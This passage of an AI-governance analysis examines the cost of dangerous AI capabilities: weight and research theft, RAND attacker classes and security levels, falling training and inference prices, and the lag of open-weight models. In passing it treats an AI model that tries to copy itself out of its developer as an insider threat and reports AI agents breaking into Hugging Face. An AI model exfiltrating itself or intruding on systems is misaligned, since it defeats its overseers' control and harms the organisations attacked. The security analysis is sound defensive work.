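Some dangerous models may need very little computing power, which is the strongest objection to controlling AI through it. Pilz and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, a valuable scientific tool that predicts the shapes of proteins, and warn that similar models could help in developing biological weapons. Training AlphaFold took about 10^20 FLOP, a thousandth as much as OpenAI's GPT-3 needed that year and a millionth of the revoked American threshold. On the assumptions used above, that would take about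 70 hours on one H100 and cost about $140.

Rules about large clusters, chip controls and satellite images are all useless against a run of that size, and a reporting threshold low enough to include it would also cover an enormous amount of ordinary research. An actor could repeat the run a thousand times with different settings for $140,000, so even the experiments fit at the bottom of tier 3.

Such a model costs far more than the computing used to train it, though. AlphaFold was trained on protein structures that scientists had spent decades determining in laboratories, and its developers had to know which design would suit the problem. If few people have measured a harmful property, an actor might have no data to train on, and gathering it could require the laboratory and expertise that the model was supposed to replace. Restricting access to the most dangerous datasets is therefore a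 better safeguard for these models than restricting chips, although it also obstructs the scientists who produce and use the data.

Pilz and colleagues still expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general-purpose models. That seems right for tasks that need planning, persuasion or many kinds of knowledge. But a general-purpose agent may also be able to install a specialised biological tool, run it and explain the output to somebody who couldn't have used the tool without help.

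## Stealing model weights and research know-how

An actor who steals a model's weights pays for the theft but not for the training. A training run the size of Grok 4's costs roughly $700 million, as part of a programme that spends billions on computing. It produces a file of perhaps a few terabytes, which would fit on a handful of disks. The developer may not notice the theft, because it still has its own copy.

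States have stolen expensive designs before. According to the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, China stole many of the plans for the F-35 fighter, whose intellectual property alone cost the United States more than $50 billion. Someone who steals an aircraft's plans still has to build and test the aircraft, but model weights are a finished product. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* says the thief needs only computers to run the model and a description of its architecture, which may be possible to infer from the weights.

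### Five classes of attacker

RAND calls its five classes of attacker OC1 to OC5, for operational capacity. The budgets in the table are upper limits for one operation, and the last column shows which tier each limit falls in.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Starting position | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some professional security knowledge | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure or access | 1 |
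| OC2 | One broadly capable security professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal infrastructure | 2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Major infrastructure, or an insider's access | 3 |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources | Top of 3 |
| OC5 | 1,000 experts, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | Top of 4 |

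No class corresponds to tier 5. An actor with $100 billion could run many operations at once and still pay for a training programme in case they all failed.

The budgets for the top classes leave out many of the attackers' resources. Divided among 100 people for a year, $10 million comes to $100,000 each, which might barely cover their pay. An OC4 attacker also has legal cover and can intercept communications, neither of which a private group with $10 million can buy. OC3 is the most mixed class because it includes insiders, such as a disgruntled senior researcher. An insider may have a tier 1 budget and still be more dangerous than a well-funded gang.

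### How RAND judged what each class can do

RAND lists 38 attack vectors in nine categories. Experts scored how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Each score estimates how likely a single operation using that vector is to succeed against an average technology company with only widely available protection. An operation succeeds if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain.

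The scores are rough averages of opinions from interviews with 32 security and AI specialists. RAND overruled an opinion only when a documented attack contradicted it. The specialists agreed fairly well about OC1 to OC3 and much less about states, whose best operations rarely become public. The scores are therefore useful for deciding what to defend against, but not for estimating the probability of a theft.

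Eight of the vectors are probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. A company that prepares only for criminals may have no defence against those eight, and stronger defences against other vectors don't compensate. If an attacker had nine ways in, and the defence on each independently had a 95% chance of holding, the chance that all nine held would be 0.95^9, or about 63%.

### The cost of an operation and the cost of training

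An OC4 operation costs at most $10 million, about a seventieth as much as a $700 million training run. If each attempt costs that much and succeeds with probability p, and the state can keep trying, a success costs $10 million/p on average. Defenders would have to stop about 69 in 70 attempts for theft to cost as much as the run. They would have to stop at least 299 in 300 for it to cost as much as the computing for the whole programme, estimated in the previous section at $3 billion to $7 billion. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can mount more than 100 such operations a year, although they have many other targets.

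An OC5 operation can cost more than the final training run. At $1 billion, it would still cost only a seventh to a third as much as the programme's computing, but the saving would no longer be enormous. A state would probably spend that much only if it lacked the chips or engineers to train its own model, couldn't wait, or wanted a model that the developer wasn't selling.

Many states have already paid for much of what an attack requires, because they develop tools and access once and use them repeatedly. RAND therefore warns that the marginal cost of an attack is far below its full cost. The fixed costs are large. The US Department of Defense allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020, and estimates of North Korea's spending range from $400 million to $800 million. In the first section's formula, F is very large for a newcomer but close to zero for an established intelligence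 agency.

### What the thief still has to supply

Running one copy of a stolen model is affordable. Two rented servers, at about $34,600 a month by the earlier estimate, would hold a model the size of Kimi K3. But those servers contain only 16 chips, while a leading developer has hundreds of thousands.

This difference matters most if the model's main value is in doing AI research. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) expect more of frontier models' value to come from such work as developers automate their own research. A thief who can run only a few copies would gain little from such a model, but those few copies might give a criminal who needs one very good hacking agent nearly everything they wanted.

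The thief also needs engineers. The developer may have arranged the weights for its own software and chips, in which case the engineers have to adapt them. Using the model as an agent also requires a harness and tools, which the thief may not have stolen. A state or a technology company could probably do all this in weeks. A small gang might get the model to run, but much more slowly than it runs for its developer.

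A stolen model loses its advantage as other models improve. If the best open-weight models keep trailing closed ones by four to seven months, a stolen copy of a model already on sale will beat the free alternatives for only about that long. A thief who spends a year getting in therefore has to target a model that doesn't exist when the operation begins. To keep up afterwards, the thief must stay in the network undetected or break in again.

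Theft is most worthwhile when the developer withholds the model, as Anthropic does with Mythos. A thief who has the weights can use the model as freely as an open-weight one.

One theft can also supply many actors if the thief publishes the weights. Anyone with a tier 2 budget could then obtain a capability that took a tier 5 programme to create.

### Thefts that are publicly known

No state or criminal group is publicly known to have stolen a leading developer's closed frontier weights. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly. The two are Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Neither leak required a break-in, because Meta had been giving LLaMA to approved researchers and Mistral had given its model to early customers.

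In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. While working with technology companies in China, he had taken confidential files about the chips and software Google uses to train and run large models. Outsiders have also tried to gain access to closed models. Anthropic says a criminal group tried to gain access to an unreleased Claude model and failed.

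This record is only weak evidence that weights are safe. RAND reports that most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of state attacks they knew of had never become public. If three thefts had occurred and each had a 20% chance of becoming public by now, there would still be a 51% chance that none of them had.

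### Five security levels

RAND defines five security levels, one for each category of attacker. SL1 should stop OC1, SL2 should stop OC2 and so on, and each level includes the measures of those below it. RAND is less confident about the top level and says only that one could plausibly claim SL5 would stop most OC5 operations.

| Level | What it mainly adds | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|
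| SL1 | Modern commercial products with sensible settings | Not specified |
| SL2 | Good practice throughout the company; weights kept only on servers | Not specified |
| SL3 | Few people with access, restricted ways of using the weights, an insider programme | 2 |
| SL4 | Isolated storage, limits on outgoing data built into hardware | 4 |
| SL5 | A completely isolated network except for models serving customers | 8 |

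The security layers are valuable because an attacker has to defeat all of them. If each layer had an even chance of stopping a particular attacker, two would let through 25% of attempts, four about 6% and eight about 0.4%. These figures hold only if the layers are independent. An administrator who controls several layers could defeat them together, and a forgotten copy of the weights on another server might have no protection.

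### Where developers stand

Outsiders can't easily tell which level a developer has reached. *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, notes that developers don't state their levels publicly. The speaker says some still keep weights on researchers' laptops, though this is becoming less common. Keeping weights on laptops is enough to put a developer below RAND's SL2 benchmark.

Anthropic's 2025 policy required strong protection against non-state attackers once a model reached a certain level of capability. Anthropic called this standard ASL-3, and its aim is close to that of SL3. Under older versions of the policy, Anthropic also promised to pause development if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time.

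Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) changed the arrangement in February. GovAI, an AI governance research institute, explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic now thinks some commitments, such as a RAND security level, make sense only if other companies match them, because it might otherwise fall behind. The commentator thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy names SL4 and recommends that the whole industry protect against insiders, including chief executives.

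A developer may not have reached the security level recommended for it. Anthropic lists preventing the theft of its models as a goal in its safety roadmap, and its first risk report, from February 2026, describes some of its security controls. Outsiders can use these documents to compare the company's promises with its later claims, but the documents are the company's own account of its security.

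Evidence about other developers is older. In an essay, IFP, a Washington think tank, criticised Google DeepMind for planning only SL2 protection for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. It also criticised OpenAI for making no concrete security commitments for models that could make biological or chemical terrorism much more likely. The essay draws on evidence up to about 2025, so both companies may have tightened their plans since.

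IFP offers a convincing explanation for weak security. A developer pays the full cost of protecting its weights but would suffer only part of the harm if someone misused them, and it falls behind if its competitors spend less. Anthropic, itself a developer, describes the same problem in its argument for matching commitments.

### Know-how that fits in a conversation

An actor that trains its own models may prefer to steal a developer's methods rather than its weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) extended RAND's framework to these methods. An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design knowledge that makes models better or cheaper, such as a new architecture, a way of cleaning training data or a trick for running a model faster.

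Such insights are valuable because they apply to every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a study of language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that the computing needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months. A rival that stole a year's worth of that progress would need about 35% as much computing (2^(−12/8)). On a $700 million run, that would save about $450 million, and some of the methods would help with the next run too.

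Stolen insights reduce training costs only for an actor with chips, data and engineers. A criminal gang can't use a training recipe, though it could sell one. Weights are therefore more useful to most actors in tiers 1 to 3, while insights may be worth more to a state or company already training large models. Some insights lose their value within weeks because another laboratory finds the same thing, while others stay valuable for years.

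Stealing terabytes of weights requires moving a lot of data, which a developer can watch for. An insight may fit into a few sentences, so a colleague could explain a new training method in a short conversation at a party. Even an hour of ordinary speech contains only about 9,000 words, or 54 kilobytes of text.

A valuable insight can be compact, like the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Insights also exist in many places at once, including code, documents, messages and researchers' memories, so a company can't keep them in one guarded data centre as it can with its weights.

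Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 attack vectors for insights, in the same nine categories that RAND used for weights. The twenty experts who took part in their workshop or contributed separately rated several vectors as feasible even for OC1, mainly because those vectors rely on the defender's mistakes rather than the attacker's skill. The experts worried most about people, including staff who reveal too much in casual conversation or at a conference.

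The new framework also has five levels, which build on the measures for protecting weights. The first two are mostly ordinary good practice, such as sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it. The third adds formal classification and monitoring of insiders. The fourth restricts foreign travel and requires staff to report relationships. The fifth limits all work on the most sensitive insights to approved buildings, perhaps with living quarters on site, and bars anyone from working in more than one of the most secret compartments.

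That last rule would especially hinder AI research, which often advances by combining ideas from different teams. Few companies would accept it to protect a technique that a competitor may soon publish. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't say which insights deserve such treatment. A company could reasonably choose the fourth level for its weights and only the second for its insights.

### Defences, and what they cost in speed

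The cheapest defence is to keep fewer copies of the weights and give fewer people access to them. Suppose each person with access has a 0.5% chance per year of stealing the weights or letting an outsider use their account. With 20 people, the chance of at least one failure in a year is about 10%. With 500, it is about 92%. Some experts RAND consulted insisted on reducing the number of people with access to the low tens, while others called that unnecessary or impractical. Much of the disagreement disappears if researchers can use a model through an interface that doesn't let them copy it.

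Defenders can also limit how fast data can leave. Transferring 2 terabytes takes under four and a half hours at 1 gigabit a second but about 185 days at 1 megabit a second, which gives the defender far more time to notice the theft.

A developer can't set the limit below what customers need, though. A service that generates a million tokens a second, at four bytes each, sends out 2 terabytes of legitimate answers in about six days. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits, some calling them an excellent tool and others ineffective and harmful to normal use. Based on this arithmetic, limits probably work much better for internal research systems than for popular public services.

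For publicly available AI services, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking the model's answers for signs that someone is using them to smuggle out data. The goal is to make a covert theft take days or years instead of minutes or hours, which would give other defences time to work. The checks would not stop someone from physically taking a disk that holds the weights.

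Insider-threat programmes add background checks to the monitoring and two-person approval described in the previous section. Thiergart and colleagues propose sorting staff into five grades, with stricter checks for those who can reach the most capable models. They doubt that a private company can vet people as well as a government can, and leave open whether developers will need government help. They also treat an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the company as a kind of insider, and many of the same defences apply.

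Confidential computing protects weights while a chip is using them. The weights arrive encrypted, and only the protected part of the processor can decrypt them, so an attacker who controls the rest of the machine still can't read them. In 2024 RAND called this a promising next step that wasn't ready for production. In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps. Nvidia's Blackwell chips relied on the host computer's processor for part of the protection, and chipmakers' security claims didn't cover physical attacks. Fixing these gaps may take years because manufacturers have to design the protection into new chips.

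Strict security slows research. Under the proposed SL5 standard, only tested and signed code could run next to the most sensitive weights, so researchers might have to wait for approval before trying a new idea. Developers would have to move large amounts of data between sites on encrypted disks. Those that spread a training run over several data centres might have to change their methods completely or stop doing so.

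### Whether SL5 is attainable soon

In 2024 RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". Some of its experts thought the SL3 measures could hold off every attacker, while others believed no system would seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit group behind the standard by Thiergart and colleagues, wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Developers would prepare the buildings, chips and staff in advance, then need six months to switch to full protection. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI are among the contributors, though the group notes that they don't necessarily endorse the whole document.

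IFP proposes a two-to-three-year national effort, led by the White House, that starts with small pilot sites. The full-scale secure data centres that follow would cost tens of billions of dollars. Some of that probably wouldn't be for security, since an ordinary one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion.

The 2028 or 2029 target seems possible for a model that a developer uses only internally, because the developer can cut its network off from the outside world. It seems much less likely for a model with millions of customers. RAND exempted such models from its call for complete isolation and said that protecting them would take more research. Even for isolated models, meeting the target depends on solving open problems. Thiergart and colleagues admit that nobody can yet reliably detect training data that a sophisticated attacker has tampered with, and their first draft mainly covers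 the measures that take longest to prepare.

### Why money buys this route slowly

Operational skill and existing access limit theft more than money does. RAND's OC5 attackers use access that their governments developed over decades. A billionaire or a newly rich state could match their $1 billion budget but would still have to find hundreds of experts, test their loyalty and train them to work together in secret. Any recruit might reveal the plan, and the defenders would probably learn more from the first attempts than the attackers would.

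A private group's most plausible shortcut to stealing model weights is an insider, who can provide access the group couldn't gain on its own. Insider controls are therefore especially important against rich actors that have no intelligence service. An established intelligence service has less need for an insider, because it can assign an experienced team as soon as its government decides the weights are worth having.

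AI may weaken this bottleneck. RAND's scores date from 2024, before any model had completed AISI's simulated company networks. An OC3 group with good agents may now be able to attempt some steps that the experts thought only a state could manage. But agents can't supply a trusted employee in the right building, and defenders can also use them to search for flaws and watch for intruders.

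## How fast the price of a given capability falls

Any list of what AI capabilities cost soon goes out of date. A capability that takes a tier 5 programme to create today will probably need only a tier 4 budget within a few years, and later a tier 3 one. The price falls gradually as chips deliver more computing per dollar and better training methods reduce the computing needed for a given ability. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the price drops at once, because others no longer have to pay to train it.

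### Cheaper chips and better methods

Hardware improves most slowly. A 2023 study cited by Pilz and colleagues found that the computing power a dollar buys in machine-learning chips doubled about every two years (about 40% growth a year). At that rate, a thousandfold fall in price would take 20 years. Calculating with shorter, less precise numbers increased computing power per dollar by up to another factor of ten, but designers can shorten the numbers only so far. The trend is also a poor guide to next year's rental price, which depends on demand for the chips.

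Better methods matter more, but estimates of how much they cut the computing needed for a given ability range from a factor of about 3 to a factor of 60 a year, depending on the author and the definition. Solid measurements support the low end. The study of language models from 2012 to 2023 mentioned in the previous section found that the computing needed halved every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. For image classifiers, Pilz and colleagues cite one study that implies a factor of 1.7 a year up to 2019 and another, with data to 2022, that implies 2.5.

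These studies count only the computing needed to train a model to a given test score. A broader definition can also include better training data, the later stages of training and gains from letting a model reason for longer, so it shows a faster decline. Distillation can make the decline look faster still if nobody counts the cost of the teacher model and the base model, as with the $20 student model described earlier.

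Training costs have fallen because both hardware and methods have improved. According to Pilz and colleagues, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, which means the price fell by a factor of about 3.8 a year. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, which would mean a fall by a factor of about 3.2 a year. Both examples are old, and leading developers now publish too little about their spending to repeat the comparison on their newest models.

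### From $100 million to $100,000

If the price of a capability falls by a factor r every year, the time it takes to fall from P to Q is:

years = log(P/Q) / log(r)

A capability that costs $100 million to create today is in tier 4. Its price has to fall a thousandfold to reach $100,000, the top of tier 2. The table shows how long this takes at four rates of decline, how long a price takes to fall one full tier (a hundredfold), and how long a $10 billion capability takes to reach $100,000.

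| Fall per year | One tier | $100 million to $100,000 | $10 billion to $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 6.3 years | 10.5 years |
| 6 times | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 6.4 years |
| 10 times | 2.0 years | 3.0 years | 5.0 years |
| 60 times | 1.1 years | 1.7 years | 2.8 years |

Neither of the training costs above fell by close to a factor of 60 a year, so the last row is best read as an outer limit. The formula also assumes that the actor can use every improvement as soon as it exists, but the actor needs someone who knows the methods, and leading developers keep some of theirs secret.

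An open release closes the same gap in a day, and the actor then pays only to run the model. That costs about $34,600 a month for a model as large as Kimi K3. For nearly everyone in tiers 1 to 3, it therefore matters far more when a comparable model becomes free to download than how fast training gets cheaper.

### Prices per token and per task

An actor who only wants to use a model pays for inference. Token prices sometimes drop abruptly, as when OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%. But a model that reasons at length may generate many more tokens to finish the same task, so the cost of the task can fall more slowly than the price of a token, or even rise.

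In May 2026, CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, compared two models of similar ability. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, cost less than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini for output ($3.48 per million tokens against $4.50) but more than twice as much for new input. On tasks that both models solved, DeepSeek's total cost was between 53% lower and 41% higher, depending on the benchmark.

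AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, found much larger differences. It compared open models with older closed ones of similar ability, using only tasks that both solved every time. A task cost $15.17 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released four months later. It cost $12.50 with Opus 4.5 and 28 cents with DeepSeek V4 Pro, released five months later. The price of roughly the same ability fell 2.5-fold in the first case and 45-fold in the second. Extending these falls over a year would give 15-fold and about 9,000-fold, so they are not a sound basis for estimating an annual rate.

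Part of the 45-fold fall seems to come from DeepSeek's pricing decisions. AISI put the cost of 100 million tokens from V4 Pro at $1.19. At the prices CAISI listed in May, the same tokens would have cost $1.45 even if all of them had qualified for the cheapest rate. A company can cut prices to win customers and raise them again later, so a lower price doesn't necessarily mean that the model costs less to run.

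A commercial test from November also gave mixed results. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, the Israeli company A Security had seven models look for flaws planted in test websites. Of the two open models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost 81 cents per confirmed flaw and GLM 5.3 cost $10.49. The closed models cost $9.54 to $31.85. These figures leave out several parts of the work, so a full search would cost more.

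### How far behind open models are

Estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight models three to eight months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI measured general ability in May, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, did the same for cyber ability in October. CAISI and AISI ran their own tests. The most recent estimate, from 3 December, comes from Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

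| Source | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability across many benchmarks, average for January to May | 4 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields | About 8 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 on an index of cyber ability | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro against earlier frontier scores | 93 days |

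The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked only about two months behind. CAISI included private tests, which a developer can't easily prepare a model for. V4 Pro scored within three points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on three mathematics competitions, where both models were close to full marks. But it scored 46% to GPT-5.5's 79% on a private test of abstract reasoning, and 44% to 78% on a private programming test. Epoch AI acknowledges that open models tend to do worse on private tests, so its estimate of four months may be too low.

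The estimated lag between open and closed models also depends on the definition of catching up. Epoch AI treats an open model as level with a closed one unless the closed one is significantly better. If the open model had to score higher, the average lag would be six months. An earlier Epoch AI report, which Özcan and colleagues cite, put the lag in 2024 at 5 to 22 months depending on the task. Epoch AI's later method gave an average of three months for a period that includes all of 2024.

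Open models also fall further behind on long tasks. AISI found GLM-5.2 four months behind on short cyber tasks but almost seven months behind on The Last Ones, the simulated company network described earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro was at least seven months behind on that network, because it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not the best closed model even then. AISI gives the network results less weight because they come from fewer tests, but the network task is closer to what an attacker would want a model to do.

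All these figures measure the age of the closed models that open ones now match. Matching today's best models could take open developers much longer if those models are a sudden large improvement. In late November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on a widely used index of general ability and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. A measured lag of a few months can therefore accompany a large gap in capability. Developers also keep some of their best models private, and Epoch AI's index leaves out models without enough public test results.

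A capability can also spread to weaker models before their average scores show it. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 was well below the frontier. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, against 28.5 for the best American models. But it finished the whole network in one of ten attempts, which Claude Mythos Preview had been the first model to do, in April. Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights by 27 July. At that success rate, an attacker who can keep trying needs about ten runs per success. Ten runs would cost $850, still within tier 1, if each cost $85, AISI's figure for a Claude Opus run of the same length.

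It takes longer for such a capability to become available on a home computer. Epoch AI's research list *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier models within a year or less.

### Who reaches a new capability first

Cheaper training helps the richest actors as well as the poorest. Pilz and colleagues describe an access effect, where actors with smaller budgets can obtain an existing capability, and a performance effect, where any fixed budget buys better performance. Because both happen at once, an actor with little money can reach last year's frontier while the largest investors move on to a new one.

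If the cost of training falls sixfold each year, an actor with $100 million could obtain a new capability that costs $10 billion today in 2.6 years, and an actor with $100,000 could obtain it in 6.4 years. But by the time it costs $100 million, $10 billion would buy a model that would have cost $1 trillion at the start. The largest investors therefore usually reach dangerous capabilities first, and have a chance to test for them and warn others. They may still miss some, which are then discovered only after the model is in wide use.

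The argument assumes that each actor's budget stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from new methods, and that actors use only models they have trained themselves. Leading developers widen their lead by continuing to raise their budgets and by keeping some methods secret, while open releases, theft and rented access narrow it.

The lead also shrinks when improving a model no longer makes it much more useful. Pilz and colleagues give the example of recognising handwritten digits, where programs passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. After that, spending more barely improved accuracy, while the cost of matching the best programs kept falling. Some kinds of misuse probably have a similar ceiling, such as email fraud, where a better model adds little once the messages read like real ones.

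RedMonk's analysts make a similar point about ordinary business use, according to *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, an article on the Japanese technology site @IT. They judge models by whether they are good enough for practical work, using the leading closed models of November 2025 as a rough standard. By that standard, open-weight models became good enough in April 2026, or by July at the latest.

### How much time defenders get

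Defenders have roughly four to seven months to prepare for a new capability before open models catch up, based on AISI's estimate of the lag. While only closed models have the capability, defenders can use it to find and repair weaknesses, and most attackers can reach it only through safeguards.

A few extra months to make repairs can greatly reduce the number of organisations still exposed. Suppose 20% of the organisations that still have a certain weakness repair it each month. After four months 41% are still exposed, after seven months 21%, and after nine months 13%. Defenders lose any time they spend waiting for access to the model, and any time that attackers save by stealing the weights or finding a jailbreak.

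Safeguards may also block defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to get help from closed frontier models, but their safeguards blocked its requests, according to @IT. It used an open-weight GLM model instead. Defenders who aren't already approved users when an attack begins get little benefit from a head start.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stopped this attack can fend off millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a critic named Papadatos calls that overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. Delangue's argument works best for online services, which one company can fix for all its users at once. Papadatos is probably right about organisations with old equipment and few technical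 staff, many of which would need more than nine months to adapt.

Lead time helps defenders least when an attack needs only a fixed level of ability. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the frontier, but that didn't matter because a published fix shows where the flaw is. A much stronger model would help a defender here only if the update reached users sooner.

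Biology may have the same problem. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model may struggle to find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker one. Once the weaker model is good enough for the attacker, further progress only makes the attack affordable to more people. Governments would then have to use the lead time on protections that don't depend on a better model, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

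### What could slow the fall

Developers can delay the spread of a capability by withholding their strongest models, as Anthropic does with Mythos. Outsiders then can't collect the model's answers for distillation, and competitors have less to copy. The delay lasts only until another developer builds a similar model and publishes it. If ten developers could build one, and each independently had a 20% chance of publishing it, the chance that at least one did would be 89%.

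Open releases may become slower and rarer. @IT reports that the delay between announcing a model and publishing its weights has grown, and that the reasons have shifted from safety reviews to commercial judgement. Meta published the weights of Llama 2 on the day it announced the model, took 96 days with Llama 3.1, and has since switched to a closed model, Muse Spark. Publishing an expensive model brings in little direct income, which may explain some of these changes. A Chinese state fund of about $8 billion works against them by supporting Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, among others.

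Some developers still publish weights but attach stricter licences. Moonshot tightened its terms between Kimi K2 and K3, and Alibaba restricts commercial use of the largest version of Qwen 3.8-Max. Such terms mainly affect honest companies. The White House hinted in July at a ban on American companies using Chinese models, and 235 companies signed a letter opposing one. A ban would also mainly affect honest companies, although it might reduce the developers' income and therefore their future releases.

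Curbs on distillation and on renting chips abroad act earlier, by making good open models harder to build. Tom's Hardware, in a forecast based on press reports, estimates that they could increase the lag of Chinese models from 3–6 months to as much as 9 months. Raschka's figure of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, published shortly afterwards, does not yet show an increase, but the model came out so soon after the new rental rule that it was probably trained mostly before it.

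If the lag did grow from four months to nine, attackers who rely on open models would get each new capability five months later. That delay is much shorter than the three to six years a $100 million capability would take to fall to $100,000 if nobody published a comparable model. The rental curbs may also make computing cheaper for customers they don't cover, including any who mean harm. Tom's Hardware cites a Bloomberg report that data centres in the region now have more computing capacity than they can rent out. They might lower their prices to fill it.

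## What an AI budget does not buy: materials, skill and secrecy

If open-weight models keep trailing closed ones by a few months, actors with modest budgets will soon be able to run most of what the leading developers sell today. Very few of them will cause a catastrophe, because most have no wish to, and those who do also need materials, skill and secrecy.

Suppose a plot requires knowledge, practical skill, materials, testing, organisation and secrecy, and the plotters have a 50% chance of achieving each. If the chances are independent, the plot has a 0.5^6, or about 1.6%, chance of success. A model that supplied perfect knowledge would double that to about 3.1%. Spending more on advice would then add nothing, because the chances of meeting the other five requirements would be unchanged.

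### How much of the task is digital

AI helps most where a computer can do the work and check the result. The table compares four kinds of harm on that basis.

| Activity | What a model can do | What it still depends on | How the attacker finds out whether it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack | Most stages | Knowledge of the target, staying hidden | Often within seconds |
| Fraud | Writing, conversation, fake images | Accounts, some real people, a way to collect money | When victims pay |
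| Persuasion | Conversation | An audience willing to listen | Slowly, from surveys or votes |
| Biological or chemical attack | Reading, planning, some design | Materials, a laboratory, trained hands | From physical experiments, if at all |

AI agents already run most stages of some computer intrusions. CSIS says developers train models heavily on skills that are easy to check, such as coding, so cyber ability tends to improve faster than other abilities.

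Fraud is nearly as digital, but the dating-app studio described earlier still had to hire people. Anthropic found about one real person for every three AI personas in the apps. The workers made live video calls and followed customers on social media, which convinced customers that the other profiles were real too. The studio paid the workers for each message, call and follow, so its labour costs grew with its business even though the AI-generated text was almost free.

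Much less of the work in biology can be done on a computer, even by experts. CSIS describes a 2026 study in which researchers used AI to design thousands of genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria. They had to make and test nearly 300 of them in the laboratory to find the 16 that worked.

### Winning the argument and finding the audience

Persuasion doesn't require a laboratory, and AI is already more persuasive in text conversations than the best people researchers have tested. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute or the University of Oxford, compared AI with human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which covers four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and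 rated it again.

The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further than they did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a chat about something else, the AI raised donations by 21 pence and the canvassers raised them by 7 pence.

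The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, in replies more than five times as long as the debaters'. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and participants were poor at noticing false claims. A propagandist therefore seems to lose little by lying, at least within a single conversation.

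One of these conversations, with six replies of 294 words, would cost roughly 15 cents at Claude Fable 5.2's list prices, including the cost of processing the earlier messages again for each reply. A tier 1 budget would cover more than 6,000 of them. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, or about £23 for a typical ten-minute conversation.

The participants, however, had agreed to take part and were paid. The political conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and few strangers will give a propagandist that much attention. Paying people $12 an hour would cost $2.80 per conversation, almost twenty times as much as the text. An actor who doesn't pay has to get past platforms' checks for fake accounts and then hold people's interest. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that how many people see a message usually varies far more than how persuasive it is.

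Most of the effect also faded. When the team contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. A campaign would probably have to reach people repeatedly or shortly before a vote, which is easier for governments, parties and companies that already have an audience.

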